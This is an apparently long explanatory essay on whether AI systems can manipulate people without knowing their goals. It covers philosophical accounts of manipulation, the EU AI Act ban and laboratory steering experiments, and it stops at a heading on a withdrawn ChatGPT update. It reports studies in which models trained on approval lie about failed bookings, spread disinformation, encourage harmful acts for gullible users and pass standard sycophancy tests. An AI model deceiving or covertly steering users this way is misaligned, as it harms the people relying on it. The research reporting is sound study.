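The method depends on how the particular victim responds. Barn swallows rarely raise cuckoos, and when researchers played them the exaggerated calls of cuckoo chicks, the swallows fed the young in their nests less. Some cuckoos also cannot adapt their calls to a new host. When researchers moved great spotted cuckoo chicks to different nests, the chicks did not come to sound more like their hosts' young.

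The thornbill experiment also resembles a test of intent that Carroll and colleagues discuss, in which researchers change how the world responds to a system's actions and observe whether the system adapts in a way that preserves its influence. The bronze cuckoo chick passes this test, but a chick with a fixed, inborn call would fail it, even if natural selection had produced the call because it fooled the hosts. Anyone who doubts that a nestling intends to deceive thornbills may conclude that the test is too easy to pass.

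The table applies several accounts to the three cases, assuming that confident wording misleads the engineer and that she doesn't know how the tool chose that wording.

| What manipulation requires | Con artist | Cuckoo chick | Pump tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Yes | Probably not | Only if aiming for approval is enough |
| Offering reasons one knows to be bad (Mills) | Yes | No | No |
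| Acting against what one believes the victim wants (Whitfield) | Yes | No | No |
| Not caring whether the influence reveals good reasons (Klenk) | Yes | Only if a chick can be careless | Yes, if a system can be careless |

Noggle's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry considers a very similar case, an algorithm that tries out versions of a website and keeps those that increase purchases, votes or time spent. He lists several possible verdicts. We could say that manipulation never requires intent, or that it does and so the algorithm doesn't manipulate anyone. He expects many people to find both of these unappealing. We could also say that the algorithm manipulates people only in a looser sense, or that its lack of concern for how it influences them is enough to count as manipulation. Finally, we could blame designers who didn't take enough care to prevent manipulation.

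### The case for a narrower word

There are good reasons to say that the pump tool doesn't manipulate the engineer. When we call people manipulative, we usually criticise their attitude to others. Mills's manipulator treats reasons as a means of moving someone rather than as justifications for what he asks. A tool with no concept of a reason can't take this attitude. Massimo Renzo argues that a manipulator uses the victim's capacity for reasoning to serve the manipulator's own ends, and it is doubtful that a program that counts approvals has any ends.

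A definition without intent also seems too broad. Carroll and colleagues imagine a system that influences someone covertly and harmfully while trying actions at random. Even if its training would reward that behaviour, the system seems to have acted by accident. The pump tool picked its opening lines at random at first, and if one of them misled the engineer, few people would say the tool was manipulating her. If the definition dropped harm as well and covered all deliberate influence, a system that arranges mathematics exercises so that pupils learn more would count as manipulative, even though it is meant to change what pupils believe.

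People may also blame the tool and overlook whoever chose to train it on approvals. Carroll and colleagues stress that talking about a system's intent does not absolve its designers.

Someone who accepts all this can still define manipulation as requiring intent, so that a solver without intent cannot manipulate anyone. That definition does not protect the engineer. If the summaries lead her to approve a worse pump, she is no better off than if a con artist had written them. Whether the solver has intent is also a separate question from whether it knows her goals. A con artist can intend to deceive people whose goals he barely knows, and a system could model her goals accurately without intending anything.

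For many practical purposes, we may not need to settle the definition of manipulation. Anne Barnhill suggests identifying the feature of an influence that leads people to call it manipulative, then asking whether that feature is a problem. In the engineer's case, the feature is that confident wording wins her approval whether or not the pump is good.

### The ban in the EU AI Act

According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" if these have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A distortion is material if it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The ban took effect on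 2 February 2025 and penalties followed on 2 August 2025, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*.

The word "purposefully" suggests that the ban requires intent, while "effect" suggests that it doesn't. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, which discusses an earlier draft, interprets "purposefully" using the same notion of intent as Carroll and colleagues. On this reading, a system acts purposefully if its behaviour forms a systematic pattern that leads to an outcome, even if it doesn't reason as a person would. The pump tool's wording would therefore not be purposeful while the tool chose it at random, but could become so once the tool had settled on confident summaries because they won approval.

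Later readings of the final law put more weight on "effect". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate anyone. The law firm Arthur Cox, in *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, draws the same conclusion from the wording of the Article. Both comment on the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025), published two days after the ban took effect. The guidelines are not binding, but Paul, Weiss expects them to influence regulators and courts. Under the guidelines, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a system breaks the rules only if it distorts behaviour beyond "lawful persuasion".

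None of these conditions requires the system to know what its user wants. A regulator could compare the engineer's acceptance rates for the two randomly chosen opening lines to show that the pump tool's wording changed her decisions. Proving that the tool broke the law would be harder, because the regulator would also have to show that it had impaired her ability to make an informed decision and that significant harm was likely. A slightly higher running cost would hardly count as significant harm, but a pump that was likely to fail and injure someone might.

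## Have people been steered in experiments by models of behaviour alone?

Models of behaviour alone have been used to steer people, at least in the laboratory. Such a *behaviour model* predicts what a person will do without specifying what they want. In the clearest experiment, people chose repeatedly between two options that carried equal rewards, and a computer system using a behaviour model got them to pick its target option 70 per cent of the time. Later experiments got a similar result with a few hand-written rules, made teams do worse at a quiz, and shifted the decisions people made with AI advice. The tasks were simple and most paid little. The researchers also knew in advance that participants wanted rewards, so it matters how far the steering systems used that knowledge.

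### Practising on a simulated person

Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, trained a neural network to steer a simulated learner whose rules they had written themselves. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a steering system against a model learned from human choices, then tested it on people.

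In the first stage, they collect records of people doing a task in its ordinary form and train a recurrent neural network to predict the choices. A recurrent network keeps a short list of numbers, its internal state, and updates the list after every event. On each trial it receives the person's last choice, the result of that choice and whatever is now on the screen. It then gives a probability for each possible next choice. Training adjusts the network to make this total as small as possible:

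L = −Σ log π(a)

Here π(a) is the probability the network gave to the choice the person made, and the sum runs over all people and trials. A choice the network gave a probability of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the total, and one it gave 0.2 adds 1.61. Better forecasts give a lower total, and the formula has no term for what would be good for the person.

In the second stage, the researchers freeze this network and use it as a simulated person. They train a second system by reinforcement learning to decide what the simulated person experiences next, rewarding it whenever the simulated person gives the response they want. Training takes hundreds of thousands of steps, which would be impractical with real people.

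In the third stage, new people do the task. The first network updates its internal state from their real choices, and the second system uses that state to select what to show them.

The behaviour models were tiny. According to the supplement by Dezfouli and colleagues, the models for the three tasks they tried on people had internal states of ten, eight and three numbers.

### Equal rewards, unequal choices

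The first task came from Dan and Loewenstein. A participant chooses between a left square and a right square 100 times. After each choice she sees a smiling face, worth one cent, or a sad face, worth nothing. Before each choice, the steering system decides whether each square will carry a reward. It must put exactly 25 rewards on each square over the session, so it can't simply pay her for choosing the target square.

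Dezfouli and colleagues trained the behaviour model on data from 484 people who had done the task without a steering system. They recruited 157 new people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. These participants chose the target 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 50 per cent one might expect from equal rewards. The simulated person had chosen it 76.4 per cent of the time.

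Participants can be steered because they never see whether the square they didn't choose held a reward. Suppose the behaviour model gives a participant a 90 per cent chance of choosing the target next. She will probably find a reward placed on the target, but has only a 10 per cent chance of finding one placed on the other square. If the system could place all 50 rewards at such moments, she would find on average 22.5 of the target's 25 rewards and 2.5 of the other square's 25.

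Simulations showed how the system created such moments. It often began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the simulated person had settled on the target, the system rewarded it only some of the time, which saved rewards for later, and used up the other square's rewards while the person was choosing the target. If the person switched to the other square, the system briefly rewarded the target more often. One simulated person tended to try the other square, find nothing and go straight back to the target. The system learned to put a reward on the other square just after each of these visits.

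The system influenced participants' choices largely by controlling the evidence they saw, so even a participant who reasoned well could be steered. If she had found many rewards on one square and few on the other, it was sensible to prefer the first.

Dezfouli and colleagues also ran the whole procedure on artificial learners that use *Q-learning*, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each option's reward and usually picks the option with the higher estimate. A system trained against these learners got them to choose the target 73 per cent of the time. The system trained on human data got Q-learners to choose the target only 55 per cent of the time, and the system trained on Q-learners got the simulated human to choose it only 58 per cent of the time.

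This exchange is evidence about premise 2 of the comfortable argument, which holds that steering requires identifying a person's goals. Q-learners pursue rewards, and presumably most of the human participants did too. A system that exploited only this shared goal should have worked about equally well on both, but most of the tested system's success depended on how each kind of learner responds to recent results.

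### Mistakes and misplaced trust

In the second task, participants saw 350 shapes in quick succession and had to press the space bar for one kind ("go") but not for the other ("no-go"). Nine in ten shapes were go shapes, so pressing became a habit. The steering system was meant to cause mistakes, and it could change only the order of the shapes, not the rewards.

It also received no information about how a particular participant was responding, and relied entirely on what it had learned from a model of 770 earlier participants. It moved more of the no-go shapes towards the end of the session, when people were more likely to press by mistake. It couldn't move them all there, because a cluster of no-go shapes would have kept people alert.

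The 139 people who saw this order made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 for a random order. That is almost a quarter more errors, but only about two extra in 350 trials. Dezfouli and colleagues argue that any significant change is an achievement in such a simple task. The result also shows that a system can affect people slightly without observing them.

The third task was a game of trust over ten rounds. In each round a human investor receives 20 units of money and can send any part of it to a trustee, a role that the steering system played. The experimenter triples whatever she sends. The trustee then returns none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the tripled amount. If she sends I units and gets R back,

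investor's earnings = 20 − I + R

trustee's earnings = 3I − R

Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded 232 people playing as investors against random repayments. The investors generally sent more after getting a larger share back in the previous round. The researchers trained a behaviour model on this data, then trained two steering systems against it, one to earn as much as possible over the ten rounds and the other to make the two players' total earnings equal.

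The selfish system began with large repayments to encourage investment, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the last round. If an investor sent very little in the early rounds, it returned up to three quarters of the tripled sum to persuade them to send more. Playing against 209 new people, it earned significantly more than either the fair system or random repayments.

The fair system also had to encourage investment. The two players earn the same when R = 2I − 10. For example, if the investor sends 10 units, a repayment of 10 leaves both with 20. But if she sends fewer than 5, the trustee earns less than she does even if it repays nothing. So this system also repaid very low investments generously at first, and only later made its repayments proportional to what investors sent. With 155 new people, it produced a smaller gap in earnings than the selfish system or random repayments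 did.

The same behaviour model, with an internal state of three numbers, therefore served two opposite purposes. It did not explain why investors send more after a generous repayment. They may want money and expect to get more of it, or they may want to return a kindness. Both steering systems relied only on the fact that investors did send more.

### A competition to steer people

Dan and Loewenstein had introduced the two-square task for the Choice Engineering Competition, a public contest meant to compare two ways of influencing people. A "choice architect" uses qualitative ideas from psychology, such as the special weight of first impressions. A "choice engineer" uses a quantitative model of how people choose and searches for the arrangement of rewards that works best on the model.

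The competition had two tracks, which the organisers planned to judge separately. Entrants in the static track submitted a fixed list of which trials would carry rewards. Entrants in the dynamic track submitted a program that could allocate the next rewards after each choice. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible fixed lists, so nobody can test them all on people.

Dan and Loewenstein simulated a Q-learner to show how much steering depends on having the right model. They tried to steer it with several arrangements, some optimised for Q-learning and others for CATIE, a rival model of human choice. The table shows how often the simulated learner chose the target.

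| How the rewards were arranged | Fixed in advance | Adapted to each choice |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised for Q-learning, the right model | 64% | 70% |
| Optimised for CATIE, the wrong model | 53% | 52% |
| Target's rewards first, the other option's last | 55% | – |

The engineer beats the simple rule about first impressions with the right model, but does slightly worse than the rule with the wrong one. If the model is right, adapting to each choice helps, because a program that adapts can still follow the best fixed list but also has other options.

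The organisers tested the entries on 3,521 people, and two papers published in 2025 seem to draw opposite lessons from the results. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025), in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, conclude that choice engineering was the most successful method. The university's press release, reprinted as Neuroscience News' *Modeling Human Behavior with Math*, explains that the best schedule was built on CATIE. The name stands for Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration, four tendencies that the model combines. According to the release, this schedule significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning and those based on intuition alone. (Plonsky designed CATIE with Ido Erev. The rules had promised that winners might be invited to co-author the paper on the results.)

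Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, report that an algorithm built on one qualitative idea, that people like regularity, beat every other entry. The algorithm, RaCaS ("Regularity as Carrot and Stick"), got 262 participants to choose the target 69.8 per cent of the time.

RaCaS begins by rewarding every second choice of the target, then every third, fourth and fifth, before returning to every fourth and then every third. Participants can discover each pattern and confirm it by continuing to choose the target. If they try the other option, the pattern stops, and it resumes only when they commit to the target again. After ten choices in a row without a reward, the algorithm makes rewards easier to get. It hides most of the other option's rewards by placing them on trials when a participant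 is firmly committed to the target, and leaves the rest until the final trials.

The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different comparisons. RaCaS competed in the dynamic track, while the organisers' preprint that Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite describes the static track. An algorithm that reacts to each choice has an advantage over a fixed list, whatever theory inspired it. RaCaS's win over the best fixed list therefore can't show that qualitative ideas are better than quantitative models. CATIE's success was among fixed lists, so it doesn't show that an adaptive program needs a quantitative model.

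Even among fixed lists, the engineers' lead over the best intuitive entry appears to have been small. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the algorithm's designers, says the team also entered fixed lists based on intuition, which put the target's rewards early and hid or delayed the others. Their best list reached about 64 per cent, which was not significantly different from the winner of the static track. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues found that the two versions of RaCaS beat the top fixed list by about 5 percentage points, which puts that list at roughly 65 per cent. The claim in the press release can still be true if it compares the CATIE schedule with the intuitive schedules as a group.

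A better comparison for RaCaS is the system built by Dezfouli and colleagues, which also adapted to each choice. It learned from data, without a theory of why people choose as they do, and reached 70 per cent on the same task for the same pay. The two studies used different participants, so the figures may be close partly by chance. Still, a good hunch about human behaviour seems able to steer people in this task as effectively as a learned model.

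### What the pattern cost, and why it worked

Participants assigned to RaCaS found about 25 rewards each, the same as they would have got by clicking at random. People assigned to the other algorithms found roughly 29 or 30, so steering by RaCaS cost the average participant about four cents.

According to Shani-Narkiss and colleagues, the loss built up as participants who liked the pattern stayed with the target and so rarely checked the other option. When they did check, they often found nothing, which gave them another reason to stay. On average, about three quarters of the rewards a participant found came from the target.

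It is unclear why the pattern attracted people. They may have enjoyed predicting the next reward, or feeling that they controlled it. They may have wanted only money and taken a visible pattern as a sign that they had worked out how to get it, or they may have disliked the uncertainty of the other option. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't distinguish between such explanations.

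If participants enjoyed following the pattern, four cents may have been a fair price. If they thought it would earn them more money, it misled them. The effect on their choices was the same either way, as with the pump engineer and confident prose.

### Bad advice and altered explanations

The tasks so far involve squares, shapes and repayments. Two other studies come closer to the situation of someone who uses an AI assistant.

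Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Lie*, had teams of three students answer 25 rounds of trivia questions with the help of an AI assistant. In each round the students answered individually, saw the assistant's answer, and discussed how to divide "influence points" among themselves and the assistant. The team scored the points it had given to whoever had the right answer. For the first ten rounds the assistant was honest and was right 75 per cent of the time. For the other 15 it tried to lower the team's score, and the students were not told.

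If the assistant lied all the time, the students would stop giving it points. It therefore had to predict how each answer would affect their trust. The researchers compared two models for this purpose. The first came from cognitive psychology and represented trust by a probability distribution with an average of

(1 + w₁s) / (2 + w₁s + w₂f)

where s and f are the numbers of right and wrong answers seen so far, and w₁ and w₂ set how strongly each kind counts. If both weights are 1, an assistant with eight right answers and two wrong ones has an average trust of 9/12, or 0.75. One lie reduces this only to 9/13, or 0.69. The second model was a neural network that learned from earlier teams how people divided their points, using a summary of the last five rounds.

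When the assistant lied, it backed the team's most accurate member so far if that person was wrong in that round, so the lie had a credible supporter.

The attack significantly reduced the teams' scores when it used the neural network. Scores also fell when it used the psychological model, but not significantly (p = 0.12). The difference between the two attacks was significant (p < 0.05). The students did learn to give the assistant fewer points, but only after it had caused much of the loss in score.

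This is weak evidence that learned models are better for steering than psychological ones. Only 25 teams took part, 12 facing one attack and 13 facing the other. The attacks also differed in more than their models. One planned to the end of the game and aimed to maximise the damage compared with having no assistant, while the other planned five rounds ahead and aimed for a low score. Musaffar and colleagues think the attack would be largely ineffective in real situations, because it needs quick and clear feedback about who was right.

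In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) changed only the reasons given for an AI system's advice. Participants made yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year or whether a defendant would reoffend. The system recommended an answer, and an explanation showed how much each fact about the case supposedly counted for or against that answer.

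The researchers recorded the decisions of 272 people across four tasks, with 15 decisions each. For each task they trained a small neural network to predict the final decision from the facts, the recommendation and the explanation. The predictions were right 65 to 79 per cent of the time. The researchers then adjusted the numbers in each explanation, step by step, until the network predicted the decision they wanted. They didn't need access to the AI system that had made the recommendation.

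The numbers in each altered explanation had to add up in favour of the recommendation, which kept the explanation plausible, but the individual numbers could still change a lot. Suppose the system recommends "more than $50,000" and the original explanation gives +0.3 for age, +0.5 for education and −0.2 for working hours, a total of +0.6. An altered version might give +0.9, +0.1 and −0.9. The total is still positive, at +0.1, but a reader who cares about working hours may now reject the recommendation.

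In one experiment, Li and Yin chose unfair decisions as the target. In the income task, for example, the explanations pushed participants to judge that men earned more than $50,000 and women less. The altered explanations made people's decisions significantly less fair than explanations from two standard methods did. When Li and Yin used the same behaviour models for benign purposes, people's decisions improved in most of the tasks. Participants generally noticed nothing odd about the altered explanations.

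Of these experiments, this one is the most like the pump tool, because the system chose justifications for a recommendation based on their predicted effect on the reader. The behaviour models were far from perfect but accurate enough to shift decisions.

### Pictures altered without a model of people

Some influence may not require predicting human choices. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) used photographs slightly altered to make image-recognition networks misclassify them. When people had to say which of two altered pictures looked more like a cat, for example, they were slightly but reliably more likely to choose the one the networks mistook for a cat.

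In an earlier paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) re-examined a claim that people can guess how networks will label pictures that look like nonsense. They found much weaker agreement between people and networks than the original study had reported, and it depended on which pictures the researchers chose and how they asked the question. Their paper concerned a different kind of picture, so it doesn't refute the later result, but it shows how sensitive such findings are to the design of the experiment.

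The networks also had some information about people, because they learned to classify photographs from labels that people had supplied. And the effect was only a small bias in what looked like a cat to people, which is much less than steering their decisions.

### How far the results carry over

The tasks are artificial, most importantly because the steering system controls nearly all the relevant evidence. A participant choosing between two squares can't look up which one pays better or ask a friend, whereas the pump engineer could talk to a colleague or inspect a pump that is already running. She would also have more time and more reason to think.

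The pay was also low. In the task with two squares, participants got 40 cents for taking part and one cent for each reward they found. The trust game offered more, since an investor who kept all her money would have earned $2 on top of the fixed payment. None of these studies shows whether the effects would persist if a bad choice cost someone a month's salary. People might be more careful, but that might not help them detect the steering.

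Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that small interventions often do very little. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of "nudges", changes to how options are presented that leave the options the same. After correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimated average effect was 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 1.16 for RaCaS. Part of the difference may be that RaCaS responded to each person over 100 decisions, whereas a typical nudge is the same for everyone. But RaCaS worked in an environment built for it, so we shouldn't expect an effect that large in ordinary life.

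A behaviour model can also fail when steering puts people in situations unlike its training data. Dezfouli and colleagues tried to limit this risk by keeping their networks small.

### What the researchers knew, and what the systems used

A defender of premise 2 might reply that these experiments don't test ignorance of goals. The researchers had told participants to collect rewards and paid them for it, so they knew what participants wanted. We can assess this reply by looking at what each steering system was trained to achieve.

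| Experiment | What the steering system scored for | Did this refer to what people wanted? |
|---|---|---|
| Two squares | Choices of the target | No |
| Go and no-go shapes | Mistakes | Only through the instructions, which defined a mistake |
| Trust game, selfish version | Its own earnings | No |
| Trust game, fair version | Equal earnings | Yes, it counted the investor's money |
| Trivia teams | A low team score | Yes, the team wanted a high score |
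| Altered explanations, unfair version | Decisions the researchers had chosen | No |

The researchers had to build in some measure of how well people were doing when the purpose was to harm a team or treat an investor fairly, but not when it was only to produce a certain response.

The behaviour model for the two squares received the result of each choice, which the researchers called a reward, but only as a number. It had to learn from the data that people tend to return to a square after a smiling face. If participants had preferred sad faces, the same training would have produced a model of people who return after sad faces. The steering system would then have used sad faces to attract them, without anyone having to specify that preference.

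The designers' knowledge of people did matter earlier, when they chose to let the system control money and smiling faces because they expected people to respond to both. If the system had controlled only the colour of the screen's border, it might not have been able to steer people even with a perfect model of their behaviour. RaCaS depended even more on human insight, since its designers began with a guess about what people find attractive.

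However, this knowledge is very general. It is enough to know that most people like money, approval and feeling that they understand what is going on. The designer of an app or an AI assistant knows this before the first user arrives, and doesn't need to find out what any particular user wants.

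## What happens when AI systems are trained to win approval?

The steering systems in those experiments could only move rewards, reorder shapes or adjust numbers. A language model writes its own proposals, so developers can train it directly on people's approval. When researchers trained language models on the choices of simulated audiences, the models won more approval and in most cases also made more false or harmful statements. In another experiment, a model learned to give harmful advice only to the few simulated users who would reward it. OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, although people had liked it in tests. Researchers disagree about how much training on approval causes such flattery, because language models tend to agree with people even before that training.

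### From a verdict to a change in the model

A language model first learns to continue human writing, and then learns from examples of good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that in the next stage, the model writes responses to a prompt, the company rates them using several reward signals, and training makes the higher-rated responses more likely. Some of these signals concern whether an answer is correct or safe, and others concern whether users like it.

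The simplest way to learn from people's verdicts is to keep the messages they chose and discard the rest. Training then adjusts the model to make this total as small as possible:

L = −Σ log π(m | a)

Here a is the item the model writes about, m is the message people chose, and π(m | a) is the probability that the model would write that message. The formula is almost the same as the one that trained the behaviour models in the task with two squares, except that this model learns to write what people picked instead of predicting it. If the pump engineer picks a confident summary over a plain one, the pump tool becomes more likely to write confident summaries, whatever her reason for picking it.

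Developers of chatbots often use a longer method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They show raters pairs of answers and train a *reward model* to give each answer a score r, so that

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Despite its name, the reward model estimates what raters choose, much like the acceptance function. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly without moving too far from its original behaviour. In the standard version, the best solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A smaller β allows larger changes.

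This step can turn a mild preference among raters into a strong habit in the model. Suppose a user says something false, and the original model agrees 30 per cent of the time. Raters choose the agreeing answer in 62 per cent of pairs, which corresponds to a score difference of about 0.5. If β is 0.25, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e², or about 7.4, and the trained model agrees 76 per cent of the time.

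*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how training on human feedback can increase sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user says even when the facts or good judgement point the other way. Roughly, this happens if the original model's agreeing answers score higher, on average, than its other answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias. If they are all tired, for example, they may agree with one another and still be wrong, so checking that raters agree will not remove the problem.

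Neither method requires the model to state what the raters want, or checks whether the raters' choices were good for them. The model could still infer what they want if that helps it win their approval.

### Simulated shoppers, voters and readers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Their instructions were to be persuasive but stay faithful to the source.

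For each item, a model wrote two messages. A separate language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated twenty people from short biographies, one of which described Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each simulated person read both messages, wrote down their thoughts and chose one. In the first of two training methods, the model learned from the message the majority chose and from the reasoning it had written before that message.

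El and Zou then tested each trained model against its original version on 1,024 new items of each kind. Llama won 56.3 per cent of the comparisons in sales, 54.2 per cent in elections and 52.8 per cent on social media. Qwen won 50.1, 52.4 and 55.4 per cent respectively.

They also used GPT-4o to check the messages for five kinds of undesirable content. The table shows the percentage of messages that contained each kind. The last column is for the second training method, in which the models also learned to predict the audience's thoughts.

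| Content | Model | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Also trained on thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populist language in elections | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
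| Disinformation on social media | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts on social media | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

The rates rose in nine of the ten rows. The exception was Llama on social media, where disinformation fell under both methods. Qwen's rate of misrepresentation rose by 57 per cent, from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, but this is only about five more pitches in 1,024. Its rate of disinformation on social media nearly tripled under the second method, an increase of about 32 posts in 1,024.

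The link between winning approval and misbehaving is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from Llama trained by the first method and the rise from Llama trained by the second. Qwen's misrepresentation rose 57 per cent with almost no gain in sales.

The checks were also narrow. A message counted as disinformation if it contained a number that was not in the source. One post about a bombing counted because it said 80 people had died, when the article said at least 78. A post with an invented quotation and no new numbers would have passed.

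El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more often. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18 per cent and populist language by 19 per cent in relative terms, but disinformation in elections did not change, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. Part of the original result therefore depended on the audience.

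To test whether the gains would carry over to real people, El and Zou showed 38 participants pairs of descriptions covering 49 products. In each pair, one description came from the original Llama and the other from Llama trained by the second method. Participants chose the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, very close to its 55.9 per cent with simulated shoppers. El and Zou calculate that a result so far from an even split would very rarely occur by chance. They treat all 925 answers as independent, although each participant gave about 24, so the calculation somewhat overstates the certainty. Participants also only said which text would make them more likely to buy, without spending any money.

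GPT-4o found misrepresentation in only 2.6 per cent of the trained model's pitches, too few to explain most of this success. Even if those pitches had won every comparison instead of half, they would have added 1.3 percentage points to a gain of about 6. Most of the gain must have come from wording that the check did not catch, some of which may have been harmless and some misleading.

### Learning which message won, and learning why

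The second training method adds another task. As well as learning to write the winning message, the model learns to predict what each member of the audience thought of both messages:

L = −Σ log π(m | a) − Σ log π(t | a, m₁, m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two messages and t is the written opinion of one simulated person. If winning people's approval required modelling their reasons, this method should do much better than the first.

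When El and Zou set the two trained versions against each other, the one that had learned the audience's thoughts did only slightly better. It beat an even split by an average of 0.19 percentage points in sales, 1.16 in elections and 1.55 on social media, with individual results ranging from 0.51 points below an even split to 3.60 above. With the second audience, its average advantage was between 1.2 and 2.2 points. When they trained GPT-4o-mini itself on sales and social media, the version that learned thoughts lost three of four comparisons, by up to 2.4 points.

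The first method therefore achieved most of the available gain using only the record of which message won. This supports the view that a system can learn to win approval without anyone teaching it why people approve, but it does not show that understanding reasons is useless for persuasion. The thoughts came from a language model, and El and Zou point out that a model trained on them may be picking up the audience's style instead of real knowledge. The second method also taught the models to predict opinions but did not make them use those predictions when writing.

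An opinion about a sales pitch is also not the same as a goal. In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. A shopper might write that she likes the sound of soft silicone. The seller would then know why she chose the case, but not what she needs it for.

Both models had already learned about people from a great deal of human writing, and the reasoning they wrote before each pitch could include guesses about what shoppers want. The experiment therefore compares two amounts of extra training on reasons, and the smaller amount was enough to win.

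Learning the audience's thoughts did not make the models more honest either. On average, the two methods had similar effects on undesirable content.

### Singling out the users who reward bad advice

Chatbot users can often rate each answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A year before El and Zou's work, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when developers train on these ratings. The training method learned from separate good and bad examples, so it did not need two answers to the same question. After each round of training, the new model talked to simulated users, received new ratings and learned from them.

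The researchers began with a version of Llama that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and tried four kinds of conversation. In one, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and usually gave bad feedback if the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage users from making the trip at all. In another, users described a harmful temptation, such as drug use or violence, and rewarded the chatbot for supporting it, and it learned to encourage them. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. Larger models from another family, Gemma, also became more harmful.

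Most people probably would not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the conversations about temptation with a mixed population, in which only some users rewarded bad advice. The background information implied that these users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when the gullible group made up only 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group and to give the rest appropriate advice. The same happened when the background information distinguished the two groups by something other than gullibility.

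The chatbot needed a sign of who would approve of which answer, but it did not have to know what either group wanted. When the researchers gave it two descriptions that differed only in the user's character, it encouraged the gullible user and gave the independent one proper advice. A recommendation platform could similarly use separate plans for cautious and trusting users if it could tell them apart.

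The models' written reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrived at its answer. But it does show that a model can produce an account of someone's interests and still give advice that damages those interests.

The targeting also made the problem hard to find. After training with 2 per cent gullible users, the model scored no differently than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores of some models but barely reduced the harm, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. Using another language model to remove bad conversations from the data often worked better, but in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of them, for example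 by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

All of these users were language models, and the researchers wrote their instructions so that some would reward bad advice. The experiment shows what training can do if such users exist, but not how many there are. Williams and colleagues admit that one of their scenarios is unrealistic because its users always enjoy the harmful act they were unsure about. They did not train on real users because of cost and ethical problems. El and Zou suggest that real people might discourage some false claims because they can draw on outside knowledge. However, Williams and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2024) in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people who evaluated their factual answers and code.

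A later experiment suggests that information about a user can change a model's answers without further training. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured *inappropriate agreement*, or endorsing a claim that calls for correction or doubt. They gave 14 models messages from particular fictional users, written to invite such agreement. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation also raised it, even when it came from a different fictional user, whereas a long piece of neutral analysis slightly lowered it. Some of the effect therefore came from the presence of any personal context rather than from information about the particular user.

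### The withdrawn ChatGPT update

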